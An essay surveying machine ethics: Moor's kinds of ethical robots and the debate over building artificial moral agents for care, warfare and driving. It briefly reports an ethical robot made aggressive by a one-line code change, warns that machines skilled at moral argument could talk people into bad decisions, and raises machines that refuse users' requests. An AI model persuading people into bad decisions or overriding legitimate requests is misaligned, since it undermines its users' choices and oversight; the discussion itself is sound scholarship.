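# Ethical robots in healthcare, on the battlefield and on the road: why designers expect robots to act ethically

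## What an ethical robot is, and the three settings

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines themselves behave ethically, as distinct from the ethics of the people who build and use them. Much of this work starts from the expectation that robots working among people will face ethical choices when nobody is available to make them. Many designers argue that the robots will therefore have to make those choices themselves. Many of the examples come from healthcare, warfare and road traffic. Critics reply that it is enough to have safe machines for which humans are responsible.

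Robots have to make choices in all three settings. In healthcare, a care robot (a robot that assists, monitors or provides company for patients or older people) brings a woman her evening tablet, and she refuses it. The robot could drop the matter, ask again in twenty minutes, or tell a nurse or the woman's daughter. On the battlefield, an autonomous weapon system, which once activated selects and attacks targets without further human action, has located an enemy vehicle with several civilians standing beside it and must choose whether to attack. On the road, a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road while a lorry approaches in the other lane. If the car overtakes now, giving the cyclist more room brings it closer to the lorry.

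Many of these questions are technical, such as whether the tablet is a mild painkiller or a heart drug, whether the people by the vehicle are civilians, and how wide the lorry is. Better sensors and data would resolve them. But even with perfect information, the care robot would need some way to weigh a competent adult's refusal against the harm of a missed dose. The weapon would need a limit on how much harm to bystanders attacking the target could justify, and international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) imposes duties to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. The car's path would still divide danger between the cyclist, the lorry driver and the passengers, even if nobody ever crashed.

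In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Vincent Müller counts a problem as ethical only if we do not readily know what is right. Killing with AI is not itself an ethical problem by this test, but whether it is permissible in certain circumstances is. All three choices pass the test. Machine ethicists often count more problems as ethical. In *Machine Ethics* (2011), the field's main collection of essays, the editors Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, find ethical concerns even in a cash machine, which might pay out to the wrong person. They also describe a demonstration robot that asks a patient to show her empty pillbox and then lectures her on taking her medicine, which they think shows little respect for a competent adult. If nearly every machine raises ethical questions, knowing that a particular robot raises them is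 little help in deciding how to build it.

### One robot, built four ways

The field's standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). His four kinds are easiest to understand through a single example, such as a robot that carries medicines round a care home.

In the simplest version, the robot follows a fixed route and opens its drawer at fixed times. Some patients get doses they would otherwise have missed, but a confused patient may take a neighbour's pills. Moor calls such a machine an ethical impact agent, because its actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Almost everything qualifies, including a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Moor also cites the robot camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. A machine's effect can also change while the machine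 stays the same. Moor imagines a program that compares dates using two-digit years, which is harmless until 2000 and misleading afterwards.

Now the designers add a drawer that unlocks only for the right patient's wristband, a cap on the daily dose, and a sensor that stops the wheels when someone steps in front. These make the robot an implicit ethical agent, a machine whose ordinary functions avoid unethical outcomes without any ethical reasoning. Moor's examples are the devices that warn pilots of nearby ground and the cash machine that checks the customer's balance. When the woman refuses her tablet, this version does whatever its programmers specified for an untaken tablet. It might sound an alarm every ten minutes, whether the tablet is a painkiller or a heart drug, and its program does not represent her right to refuse.

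In Moor's phrase, an explicit ethical agent acts *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. Its program would represent the harm of a missed dose and the patient's right to decide, along with a method for settling conflicts between them, and would use these to choose between waiting, asking again and calling a nurse. Anderson and Anderson, following an earlier paper of Moor's, compare such an agent to a chess program, which represents the board, identifies the legal moves and rates each one by how well it serves checkmate. An explicit ethical agent likewise represents the situation, identifies the possible actions and rates each one by an ethical theory.

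A full ethical agent would also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something), and people could hold it responsible for its judgments, as they do the nurse. Moor doubts that robots will reach this stage in the foreseeable future, if at all. He thinks machine ethics can still go ahead by aiming for explicit agents, because full agents are too high an aim for now and stopping at implicit ones would be "to be content with too little". His opponents reject this last judgment.

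The steps between the kinds are very uneven. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, graded his own laboratory robot on Moor's scale in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), on Robohub. He saw a small step from impact agents to implicit ones, a much bigger one to explicit agents, and a huge gulf before full agents, the only examples he knew being adult humans of sound mind. His robot simulates each of its possible next actions, estimates the consequences and applies harm-minimising rules that its programmers fixed in advance. Winfield classes it as an explicit agent but also calls it an "ethical zombie", since it cannot justify what it does. Moor proposed judging a robot's ethical competence either by comparing its decisions with people's or by asking it for justifications. Winfield's robot can be judged only the first way, though Moor thought justifications would be the more credible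 evidence because people disagree so much about ethics.

Learning makes the distinction between implicit and explicit even less clear, because a neural network picks up patterns from examples and nobody writes its rules down. Anderson and Anderson report the view that a network trained to behave ethically falls in a grey area between the two.

### What counts as an artificial moral agent

An artificial moral agent is a robot or program that reasons about what is right in a situation without live input from a person. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), who criticize the project of building such agents, define them similarly in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, but add that the reasoning must aim beyond safety and security. Formosa and Ryan, who defend the project, accept much the same definition in *Making Moral Machines*. They describe a machine that can take in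 information from its surroundings, make ethical judgments on its own, and act on them in complex and novel situations.

Formosa and Ryan reserve the term for Moor's explicit and full agents. They argue that a kettle that can burn a hand does not act in any meaningful sense, and that adding a circuit-breaker just makes it a safe kettle. This narrows the dispute to whether to build anything beyond implicit agents, since nobody objects to safe and reliable robots.

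The definition is less demanding than the name suggests. Müller points out that some authors use the term for a being with rights and responsibilities, while others borrow the word "agent" from software engineering, where it implies neither. Designers usually use the less demanding sense. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, set aside the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and describe the engineering task as getting artificial agents to act "as if" they were moral agents.

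An artificial moral agent also does not have to handle every kind of ethical problem. Formosa and Ryan distinguish agents limited to one domain from general ones, which are still a long way off. For example, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is a component that checks a military robot's proposed actions against ethical or legal rules and blocks or changes them, but it cannot advise a doctor about a patient's privacy. Formosa and Ryan's minimal example is a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewest, because its program treats maximising total happiness as right. They think engineers could probably build a very crude version already, but they treat whether anyone should build one as a separate question.

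### Working in a moral setting and having a moral role

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and being given a moral role, in which the machine rather than a person settles an ethical question. Much of the argument depends on this distinction. A therapy dog in a home for older people is in a morally charged situation, and it could hurt someone. Its trainers make it safe and reliable, but they do not teach it to reason about right and wrong. A heart monitor in intensive care is also in a morally charged situation without having a moral role.

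Their most telling example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency phone calls and links the caller's speech and breathing patterns to the risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on the call, but Corti passes its finding to the human operator, who makes the decision and is responsible for it. So the growing number of robots in hospitals and armies does not by itself show that robots must reason ethically. Müller makes the same objection, calling it a "dubious inference" to go from machines that act in ethically relevant ways to the need for a machine ethics.

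The point is sound, but it applies more fully in some settings than in others. In a care home a nurse is often within call, and the robot could report the refused tablet and leave the rest to her. But somebody has to decide which refusals are worth reporting, since a robot that reports all of them takes away some of the patient's privacy. If the care home sets that rule with the patient, people keep the moral role. A human operator can approve a weapon's strike if the communications link holds and there is time. The car is the hard case because nobody can approve its passing distance in the second or two available, so either engineers fix a rule beforehand or the program works out an answer on the spot.

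When engineers fix a rule for a situation they foresaw, a person has settled the question in advance. Designers doubt that this will always be possible. Allen and colleagues observe that hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, and that no person or group may fully understand how the assembled system will respond to new inputs. In *The Conscience Of The Machine*, Wendell Wallach writes that designers can make a machine "operationally moral" if they can predict every situation it will meet. If they can't, he argues, it needs "functional morality", which means processing moral considerations as it selects a course of action. Whether robots in care, war and traffic already meet situations their designers can't predict, and whether people could keep them out of such situations, are partly questions of fact.

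A program can also weigh ethical duties and leave the decision to a person, such as a doctor. Susan Anderson, as Anderson and Anderson relate, recommends starting with advisory programs of this kind before anyone builds machines that act on their own conclusions. Moor goes further, allowing that people may rightly refuse a robot a moral role even if it would perform the role well. For example, a woman could justifiably prefer to choose her next meal herself even if a robot were competent to choose it. He would consider an exception where people are too biased or too disorganised to decide well, as in the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina.

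### From Asimov to a research field

The idea began in fiction. Waldrop (1987) recounts in *A Question of Responsibility* that Isaac Asimov, tired of stories in which robots destroyed their makers, began writing in 1940 about robots with built-in safeguards. Under Asimov's three laws, a robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. The stories depend on conflicts between these laws. Moor adds that the first law, taken seriously, might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins trace the term "machine ethics" to Waldrop's article in *AI Magazine*.

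Organised research came much later. In 2005 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, hosted a symposium that Anderson and Anderson's *Robot Be Good* describes as the first international one on machine ethics. The AAAI (2005) contents list includes a paper on Asimov's laws and another on "Utilibot", a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good. In 2009 Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* distinguished top-down methods, which program a moral theory directly, from bottom-up methods, which generalise from many particular cases, and favoured combining the two.

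### What the evidence can show

Designers who expect robots to act ethically are claiming that ethical choices will come up in a robot's work, that no person will be in a position to make them, that a robot could make them acceptably, and that people should let it. Arguments can show that one of these claims does not follow from another, as the Corti example does, but establishing how a machine will perform on a ward or a road requires evidence from machines. A working design or a simulation proves that a program can apply ethical considerations to the cases its builders had in mind, whereas the designers' expectation is mostly about cases the builders did not have in mind. Tests of robots that learn their behaviour are better evidence for the expectation, since nobody has written out the response to each situation, though they still cover only the situations the testers thought to try.

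Experiments and surveys show what patients, soldiers and road users expect of robots and would tolerate, but not what is right. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins note that people's acceptance of location tracking on their phones does not make it acceptable. The record of robots in use bears most directly on whether robots need a moral role. If robots work for years with fixed safety functions and a person on call, and the feared choices seldom arise or people handle them, the case for giving them one weakens. Repeated harm in situations that no designer foresaw would strengthen the case that fixed rules are not enough. Laws and official policies are evidence of which decisions governments will let a machine make and whom they intend to hold responsible, though governments can be too permissive or too strict.

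## The general reasons designers give, and the replies to them

Machine ethicists give several general reasons for building artificial moral agents, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject all of them. They count six reasons but discuss seven: that such machines are inevitable, would prevent harm, would cope with complexity, would win public trust, would refuse to be misused, would judge better than people do, and would teach us about morality. They think the reasons sound convincing mainly because they support each other.

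Formosa and Ryan answer all seven and defend artificial moral agents for some uses. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies from eight authors, including Winfield and both Andersons, which makes their disagreements easy to see. They all accept that the research is worth doing but agree on little else.

### Inevitability

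Wallach wrote that robots able to make moral decisions "will become a technological necessity". The argument is that robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies, that they will meet situations there in which someone could be harmed, and that a robot in such a situation has to reason about ethics. Nobody disputes that robots are spreading. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 41,000 professional service robots sold in 2015, a quarter more than in 2014. In support of the second step, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz argues that almost any everyday situation can become a moral dilemma for a machine if both acting and doing nothing might hurt someone.

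Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute the third premise. If a chance of harm were enough to require ethical reasoning, factory robots would need it, since they sometimes injure or kill people. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, internet-connected televisions and kettles would need it too. Something can work where lives are at stake without taking on a moral role, as illustrated by the therapy dog and Corti, the program that advises emergency operators.

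Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors, replies that Corti is the wrong example because it does only part of the operator's job. If a task requires moral judgment when a person does it, he argues, a machine that takes over the whole task takes over that judgment too. An emergency service with no human operators would need a system whose conduct operators would find morally satisfactory. Another co-author, Alejandro Rosas, disagrees, arguing that Corti remains an adviser only because it cannot yet reliably tell whether a caller is in danger of a heart attack. Once it could, it could send the ambulance under a fixed rule, without ethical reasoning, much as a cash machine dispenses money. Rosas seems right as long as there are enough ambulances. With one ambulance and two callers, someone has to decide which caller gets it first, though the service could still write a rule for that in advance.

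Even the proponents mostly give up the claim that explicit ethical agents are inevitable. Winfield agrees with the critics that they are not. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, says only that they will become necessary in healthcare, because there are too few carers. He also asks whether residents would not be better off with a therapy dog that understood their values, if such a dog were possible. Perhaps they would, but that is an argument from benefit, not necessity. Formosa and Ryan add that the inevitability of an outcome is no reason to favour it.

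Fossa accepts that people could keep moral decisions for themselves, either by refusing to automate a task or by building a machine that stops and waits for a person whenever a moral question comes up. He expects neither to happen reliably, because a machine that keeps stopping is less attractive and because such decisions seldom rest on moral considerations alone. He may well be right about the market, but that is evidence only of what companies will want to sell.

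### Preventing harm

Scheutz also gives the plainest version of the argument from harm. Robots can hurt people, and he thinks the only way to minimize the harm is to build robots that detect and resolve moral situations much as humans do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers have always had other ways to prevent harm. Lawn mowers have blade guards, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. If preventing harm is the only aim, they say, designers should call their products safe robots, because calling them "moral" encourages users to believe that the robots care about them.

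Formosa and Ryan give the best reply, a list of cases in which safety features are not enough. A robot with only safety features will avoid knocking you into a river but will not pull you out if you fall in. A triage robot with too little medicine has to put one patient's safety before another's. A robot designed only for safety would press a patient to take medicine she has refused. Fossa adds the case of a very weak but clear-headed patient who has decided to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her, gently and safely, yet many people would think it had wronged her.

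Some critics reply that better hardware would help more than better ethics. In an experiment of Winfield's, a guard robot tried to stop others from falling into a hole but could not save them all. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argued that the robot needed to be more capable, not more ethical. Formosa and Ryan accept that greater capability makes such failures rarer, but point out that it will never remove them all.

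These examples show that ethics involves more than safety, but not that the robot must do the weighing itself. A care home could instruct its robot never to feed a competent patient who refuses food, and the robot would then only have to recognise a refusal. In Poulsen and colleagues, Rosas similarly argues that today's healthcare robots need only be implicit ethical agents.

Poulsen would add some ethical choice to a safe design. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, because the user values independence, but takes them back if he is about to hit someone. Safety always takes priority. Whether the wheelchair needs ethical reasoning depends on whether its designers could have decided in advance when it should hand over the controls.

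### Complexity

According to the argument from complexity, designers often cannot decide in advance what a robot should do, because nobody can write a rule for a situation that nobody has foreseen. Allen, Wallach and Smit concluded that robots will increasingly need "ethical subroutines" of their own as they become more sophisticated and work in more kinds of places.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that we can restrict where the robot works. The designers of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, cannot predict its next move, but this troubles nobody because all it can do is play Go. In later work, which Formosa and Ryan discuss, Robbins calls this strategy "envelopment". A dishwasher washes dishes inside a box, so it cannot hit anyone, as a humanoid robot at the sink might. Self-driving cars would similarly need special zones that have signs readable in any weather and exclude pedestrians, cyclists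 and human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside these zones would still be exposed to human drivers, whom they consider more dangerous. An animal could also get into the zone, or a car could break down in front of another.

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) give the most precise version of the argument in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*. They point out that a complicated environment does not always pose complicated ethical problems. A program running an automated factory may face very hard technical problems, but its ethical rule is trivial if the only moral concern is that the machines stop when a person walks in. Similarly, a system that offers a patient insulin at a set blood sugar level follows a simple rule, even though estimating that level from video is difficult.

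Cave and colleagues speak of "moral complexity" only when ethicists cannot state a general rule specific enough to act on and the situations are too varied for designers to list in advance. Otherwise, designers can program the rule or go through the cases one by one. Both conditions may hold when a patient's health conflicts with her autonomy, or when a machine has to decide under uncertainty, weighing the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed emergency.

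Both sides can therefore investigate how varied refusals of medicine are for a particular robot on a particular ward, and whether nurses and ethicists could agree on rules for them. The Andersons say in Poulsen and colleagues that machines should not act autonomously in domains where there is no consensus on what is right.

Together these conditions leave a fairly narrow range of cases for artificial moral agents. If experts can state the rule, a machine can follow it, and if they disagree about the cases, a person should decide. The designers' argument is strongest where experts agree about particular cases but cannot state the rule behind their judgments. The Andersons work in this range, deriving principles from cases on which ethicists agree, and they report that their machines have behaved well in situations nobody anticipated. But Winfield does not think complexity gives a special reason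 for building such machines, since every robot is somewhat unpredictable in a world with people.

### Trust in unpredictable machines

Wiegel, another machine ethicist, argued that building artificial moral agents would increase our trust in machines that act on our behalf. The premises are that people will not accept autonomous machines they distrust, and will trust a machine more if it has some moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what the public is supposed to trust. If it is the algorithm, developers should open it to scrutiny. If it is the designers, they should follow a code of conduct. If it is the development process, it needs standards and certificates. All of these measures could apply equally well to a robot with no ethical reasoning.

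Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also accuse machine ethicists of contradicting themselves by claiming both that robots are unpredictable (the argument from complexity) and that we should trust them (the argument from trust). They allow that we may trust unpredictable people, but think it inconsistent to expect both of a machine.

The charge of contradiction fails, because we can be confident about what someone will not do even when we are unsure what they will do next. We can predict that AlphaGo's next move will be legal and probably strong without knowing which move it will make. Rosas argues in Poulsen and colleagues that a robot is dangerously unpredictable when it understands the world but has no moral directives, so giving it some is a way to make it trustworthy.

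Formosa and Ryan, drawing on work by Roff and Danks, distinguish trust based on reliable behaviour from trust based on understanding why someone acts. A weapon with ethical constraints is harder to predict than a simple bomb, because it might not explode if it detected a child nearby, so we would trust it less to behave reliably. But someone who knew its constraints could still trust it because they understood why it acted. On this view, adding ethical reasoning can lower trust based on reliability while raising trust based on understanding.

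A weaker version of the charge is sound. If engineers cannot foresee how a complex system will respond to new inputs, they may not be able to foresee how its ethical component will respond, because that component is part of the system. Ben Byford, a co-author of Poulsen's, warns that an artificial moral agent built with machine learning could be as hard to examine as any other black box. Designers should therefore provide evidence that the ethical limits hold in unfamiliar situations, which is the hardest kind of evidence to get.

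Winfield doubts that ethical reasoning has much to do with trust. He would like an older woman to be able to ask her care robot why it just did something, or what it would do if she fell. If the robot behaved as she expected, she might come to trust it over time, whether or not it reasoned about ethics. He adds that nobody will know whether people trust moral machines more until there are field trials.

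Cave and colleagues describe a case in which ethical explanations would matter more. People can judge a program that recommends patients for one cancer treatment by counting deaths and complications. But a program that made all of a hospital's treatment decisions would have to choose which groups of patients to put first, and people couldn't tell from such counts whether it had chosen rightly, so they would need to hear its reasons. Cave and colleagues also warn that a machine good at giving moral reasons could persuade people to accept bad decisions.

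### Preventing misuse

In the film *Robot & Frank* (2012), a retired burglar gets his robot to help him commit burglaries again. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the film to introduce the argument that people will ask robots to do wrong, that a robot that cannot recognise wrongdoing will obey, and that robots therefore need enough moral reasoning to refuse. They name no proponent of this argument, but object that it is often unclear which requests are wrong, and that a robot that refuses requests restricts its user's freedom. If an older person at home asks her robot for a fourth glass of wine, for example, it may be unclear whether the robot would be contributing to her poor health by fetching it or simply doing its job.

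The proponents disagree about whether the robot should bring the wine. Formosa and Ryan say that a relative in the robot's place should usually fetch it, because we do not normally override people's choices for the sake of their health. In a paper with colleagues, Poulsen ranks wellbeing above pleasure, which suggests that the robot should refuse. The Andersons would consult the doctor's instructions. If the doctor has asked to be told about heavy drinking, the robot should contact her and not bring the glass. Erica Neely thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. A robot meant for fetching things is like the grabber people use to reach a high shelf, and should bring the wine. A robot that the person has accepted as a guardian of his health should probably refuse, though perhaps not if he is dying and the wine would comfort him.

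Formosa and Ryan treat questions about a robot's ethical settings as complications to work through, which is reasonable for many purposes. But a robot built to refuse misuse has to identify it, and people who have thought hard about the subject disagree about what a robot should do about a single glass of wine.

The critics' other example is a car that will not start if its breathalyser detects alcohol. A couple have been drinking at home, an argument turns violent, and the woman runs to her car to escape, but it will not start. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want to show how much the right answer depends on circumstances, since letting her drive might save her life or kill two other people. The lock, though, follows a fixed rule and does no moral reasoning. As Formosa and Ryan point out, a simple car cannot even consider the danger she is in, so the example counts against fixed rules at least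 as much as against moral machines.

Poulsen would still never make a breathalyser an artificial moral agent, because it could have to choose between two serious harms. An emergency override that started the car and alerted the police would make such an agent unnecessary and leave the decision to the woman.

Preventing misuse is probably the weakest of the seven reasons. Neely calls it "pretty bad", noting that someone could drop almost any heavy object out of a window, yet we do not make all objects light. Winfield thinks ethical robots create a new danger. He and Vanderelst turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. This was easy because the robot's ethical rules took up only a few lines, which made them a single point of failure.

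### Better judgment than humans

The computer scientist James Gips suggested in 1994 that few people live as moral saints but that a robot could. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further and proposed that humans should leave the planet to machines, which he said would behave much better. The argument is that bias, selfishness, emotion and fatigue make people judge badly, and that a machine need have none of these. Ronald Arkin makes a similar claim about robots and soldiers.

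Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that "better" requires a standard, and philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths and how anyone could know them. Making the same choice every time is good only if the choice is right. Some philosophers and psychologists also regard emotion, which machines lack, as a necessary part of moral judgment.

Rosas answers the first point well in Poulsen and colleagues. He argues that we accept human rights and democratic law without waiting for philosophers to settle the nature of moral truth, and that these already provide a moral minimum that machines could share. He also thinks that people usually do wrong out of temptation rather than ignorance of the rules, so a machine built without selfishness would lack that fault.

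Formosa and Ryan give the example of a driver who must suddenly either hit a tree, killing himself, or hit a child. He can only act on instinct, while a car's program might have time to take moral considerations into account, so they conclude that the car could act morally better than the driver. But engineers who set a rule months beforehand have far more time than either, so the example shows that the car has an advantage over a panicking driver, not over a carefully chosen rule.

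Other proponents do not claim that machines would judge better than people. Neely expects an artificial moral agent to be about as good as a person at moral thinking, though perhaps better at keeping many factors in mind. Winfield says the few laboratory prototypes are in no sense better than humans at moral reasoning. He gave a robot an evenly balanced dilemma and concluded that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve dilemmas better than people.

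The argument assumes that a machine without human weaknesses will have good judgment, which is doubtful. A machine with no self-interest can still misread a situation or apply a bad principle. Cave and colleagues add that machines often fail where people would not, which makes their mistakes hard to anticipate. A small but systematic error by a large carmaker would also recur in every car it sold, so it could affect far more people than one driver's bad habit.

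### Losing moral skill

Even if machines judged better than people, relying on them might have a drawback. The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins connect this worry with Aristotle's view that practising moral judgment is part of a good life. On that view, even excellent decisions made on our behalf could leave us worse off. Formosa and Ryan, citing Vallor, take the worry most seriously in care work, because it exercises important moral skills and the people receiving care are vulnerable.

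Cave and colleagues explain how the loss might happen, using what the writer Tim Harford calls the paradox of automation. An automated system hides people's incompetence by correcting their mistakes, and skilled people get out of practice. Then the system fails in an unusual situation, and an unpractised human has to take over. Harford's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded poorly to a stall. Similarly, nurses working alongside a medication robot might never learn when to press a reluctant patient, and they would have to step in only for the strangest cases.

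Several proponents think this worry is overblown. Poulsen compares it to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful, and says nobody has shown that complaint to be true. Neely notes that she owns a calculator but still does some arithmetic herself. Formosa and Ryan say that people would still exercise moral judgment in their relationships, in deciding how to live, and through novels and video games.

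These replies suggest that people are unlikely to forget how to be moral in general. They do not answer the narrower worry, because a nurse's friendships and novels give her little practice in judging whether a confused patient really means to refuse a tablet. The comparisons with pilots, writing and calculators are only analogies, and none of these authors reports measuring anyone's moral skill before and after working with such a machine.

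### Understanding morality better

Gips also hoped that programming ethics would teach people about ethics. A computer needs every step spelled out, so anyone who tries to program an ethical theory will discover what the theory assumes, and may learn to behave better. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason. Psychologists have found that circumstances, emotions and our evolutionary past influence moral judgment.

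This misses much of what Gips hoped for, since he wanted to learn about the theories as well as how people behave. Formosa and Ryan also have a concrete example. The Andersons say their program MedEthEx extracted from experts' judgments a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. Winfield uses his robots to test an idea about the mind, that agents choose actions by simulating what will happen.

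This reason has held up best of the seven, though its critics can fairly ask whether ordinary philosophy would have found the same principle. However, it justifies only research, because doctors can use a principle that a program has helped to find without any robot needing to act on it.

### Keeping responsibility with people

Some critics object to the whole project because they worry about who will be held responsible. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins report, Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller want designers to keep responsibility "tethered to humans". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots should remain in people's service and that we should deliberately build them not to be moral agents. She assumes that people will own robots and so will be responsible for what the robots can do. If we see a robot as an agent in its own right, we may blame it when we should blame its maker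 or owner.

Formosa and Ryan regard this as a practical problem that laws can solve. An owner can be responsible for what a dog does without controlling its every movement, and a legislature could likewise make manufacturers or owners liable for self-driving cars, or require insurance. Formosa and Ryan concede that such laws may not satisfy people who want a particular person punished. The Andersons are trying to build explicit ethical agents, but they too want the blame to fall on designers and builders.

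The two sides may therefore be closer than they look. Fossa, in Poulsen and colleagues, thinks that Johnson and Bryson object to machines as full moral agents that bear responsibility. He doubts they would object to tools that work within moral constraints people choose. If he is right, part of the dispute is over the word "agent". But critics who want people to keep the moral role would still object to a tool that settles ethical questions nobody has settled in advance.

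Cave and colleagues warn that people may come to have moral obligations to ethical machines. They list three other risks: failure or corruption, the imposition of one group's values, and the weakening of human responsibility and skill. Some philosophers hold that a being capable of sophisticated reasoning has interests that others must respect. If people came to see ethical machines as such beings, they might feel unable to switch them off, which would be very disruptive in a society that depended on them. Formosa and Ryan reply that the domain-specific machines now in prospect are too limited to have any important moral status.

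The risk of imposing values is more immediate. Many philosophers think that some values cannot be measured on a common scale, so possible actions have only a partial ordering, which means that for some pairs of actions, neither is better and they are not equally good either. A machine facing such a pair must still act, and its programmers have to choose how it decides. One doctor's way of deciding affects her own patients, but a care robot sold around the world would apply its programmers' way in every home that used it, even if they never noticed that they had made a choice. The critics' safe robots also carry this risk, because a fixed rule would spread in the same way.

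### A halt to sales, or limits on use

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium on the commercial sale of robots that their makers claim have ethical reasoning skills. This would let academics keep studying the subject while protecting users and the wider public from the products. The moratorium would last until machine ethicists offered better reasons.

Winfield replies, in Poulsen and colleagues, that a halt is "premature", because as of 2019 nobody had begun to develop explicit ethical agents commercially, and the only ones he knew of were a handful of laboratory prototypes. But he also has doubts about putting them to use. He thinks they would first need a public consultation, then tougher testing and closer regulation than other robots. In practice this is close to what the critics want. The absence of products is also a weak argument against a halt, since it is easier to stop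 a product before companies and customers depend on it.

A more serious problem is that the proposal targets robots advertised as reasoning ethically, so a company could avoid it by dropping the word "ethical" without changing the program. If the main danger is that buyers will think the robot cares about them, a rule against misleading labels would address it more directly. A rule meant to stop machines from settling ethical questions has to cover what the program does.

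Other proponents would limit what the machines may do. Poulsen wants care robots to have "limited moral freedom", meaning that they may make ethical choices only in situations fixed beforehand, and only where safety comes first. They would adapt to each patient's values within those bounds. He would not give this freedom to a surgical robot, because a change of plan during an operation could injure the patient. The Andersons would instead keep people in charge wherever there is disagreement about the ethics, so a robot might pass one of these tests and fail the other.

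### Contesting a machine's decisions

Limits on use do not help someone who thinks a machine has already wronged her. Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, proposes five grounds for challenging it. The ethical ground is that its decision had bad consequences, broke a duty or showed a lack of virtue. The epistemological ground is that it relied on false, missing or biased information. A person could also object that the machine cannot explain itself, or that it performs badly in practice even when its information is correct. The last ground, which Aijaz considers the most important, is that people cannot give it feedback, intervene or overrule it.

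The challenger also records how far the effects reach, from one individual to the whole world, and when in the product's life the challenge is made, from concept to redesign. Aijaz's examples include a robot vacuum cleaner that mistakes a pet turtle for a pest, a hospital system that allocates scarce treatment, and a military drone that mistakes a civilian's selfie stick for a weapon. These cases are illustrations, and she does not report a trial with real complaints. Because the challenger chooses the scores without a fixed scale, the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how serious a complaint is.

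Aijaz acknowledges that challenges usually come after a product is on sale, that the legal routes are unclear, and that medicine and war may leave no time for a challenge. The lack of time matters a great deal, since designers want robots to make ethical choices partly because no person will be available in time. If a nurse can overrule a care robot before it acts, the robot could usually have asked her first. The civilian with the selfie stick cannot challenge the drone before it fires, although an inquiry afterwards might change what other drones do.

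## Care robots designed to weigh duties to a patient

The case for giving care robots ethical judgment starts with a shortage of staff. Across 31 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, there are on average five long-term care workers for every 100 people over 65. The Italian magazine Panorama reports that this OECD figure has barely changed in over a decade. It also cites international estimates that industrialised countries would need over 60% more of these workers by 2040 just to keep the present ratio of carers to patients. Designers such as Poulsen conclude that robots will have to take over some of the carers' work, including some of the judgment it requires.

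A shortage of carers is a reason to build machines that lift, fetch and remind, but much of that work needs no ethical reasoning. The designers' argument for ethical robots depends on a smaller group of tasks in which respecting a patient's choice can damage something else that matters, such as when a patient refuses to take a tablet. Robohub asked its readers about a similar case, in which an elderly woman called Annie lives at home with a robot responsible for her safety and well-being.

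Relatives may also want to know how she is. Hyodol, a talking doll for older people in South Korea, lets relatives and social workers see whether its owner is eating, sleeping and moving. According to Panorama, it alerts them after 24 hours without activity. A daughter might want an alert much sooner, even if her mother wants none sent. The fixed limit is also the same for frail and healthy owners. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson think a robot could do better by weighing its duties in each situation.

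### Learning a principle from cases

Anderson and Anderson began with a program that advised people, MedEthEx, which they date to 2006. It dealt with a single question, whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program weighed three duties from medical ethics: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy.

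Philosophers call these prima facie duties, meaning that each one holds unless another outweighs it. People should keep their promises, for example, but should break a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. There is no accepted formula for deciding which duty outweighs the others. The Andersons therefore collect cases in which ethicists agree on the answer and have a program find a principle that fits all of them.

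*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a general version of this program. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, says which is right, and lists the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each feature gets a whole number, positive if the action involves it and negative if the action lacks it. The program infers duties to increase or reduce each feature from these numbers, and so represents each action as a row of scores. It then subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one.

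Their published worked example is about a car that can take control from its driver. Three of the duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy. Suppose a driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) on the three duties, and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist says to leave the driver alone, so subtracting the rejected action's scores from the preferred action's gives (0, 0, 2).

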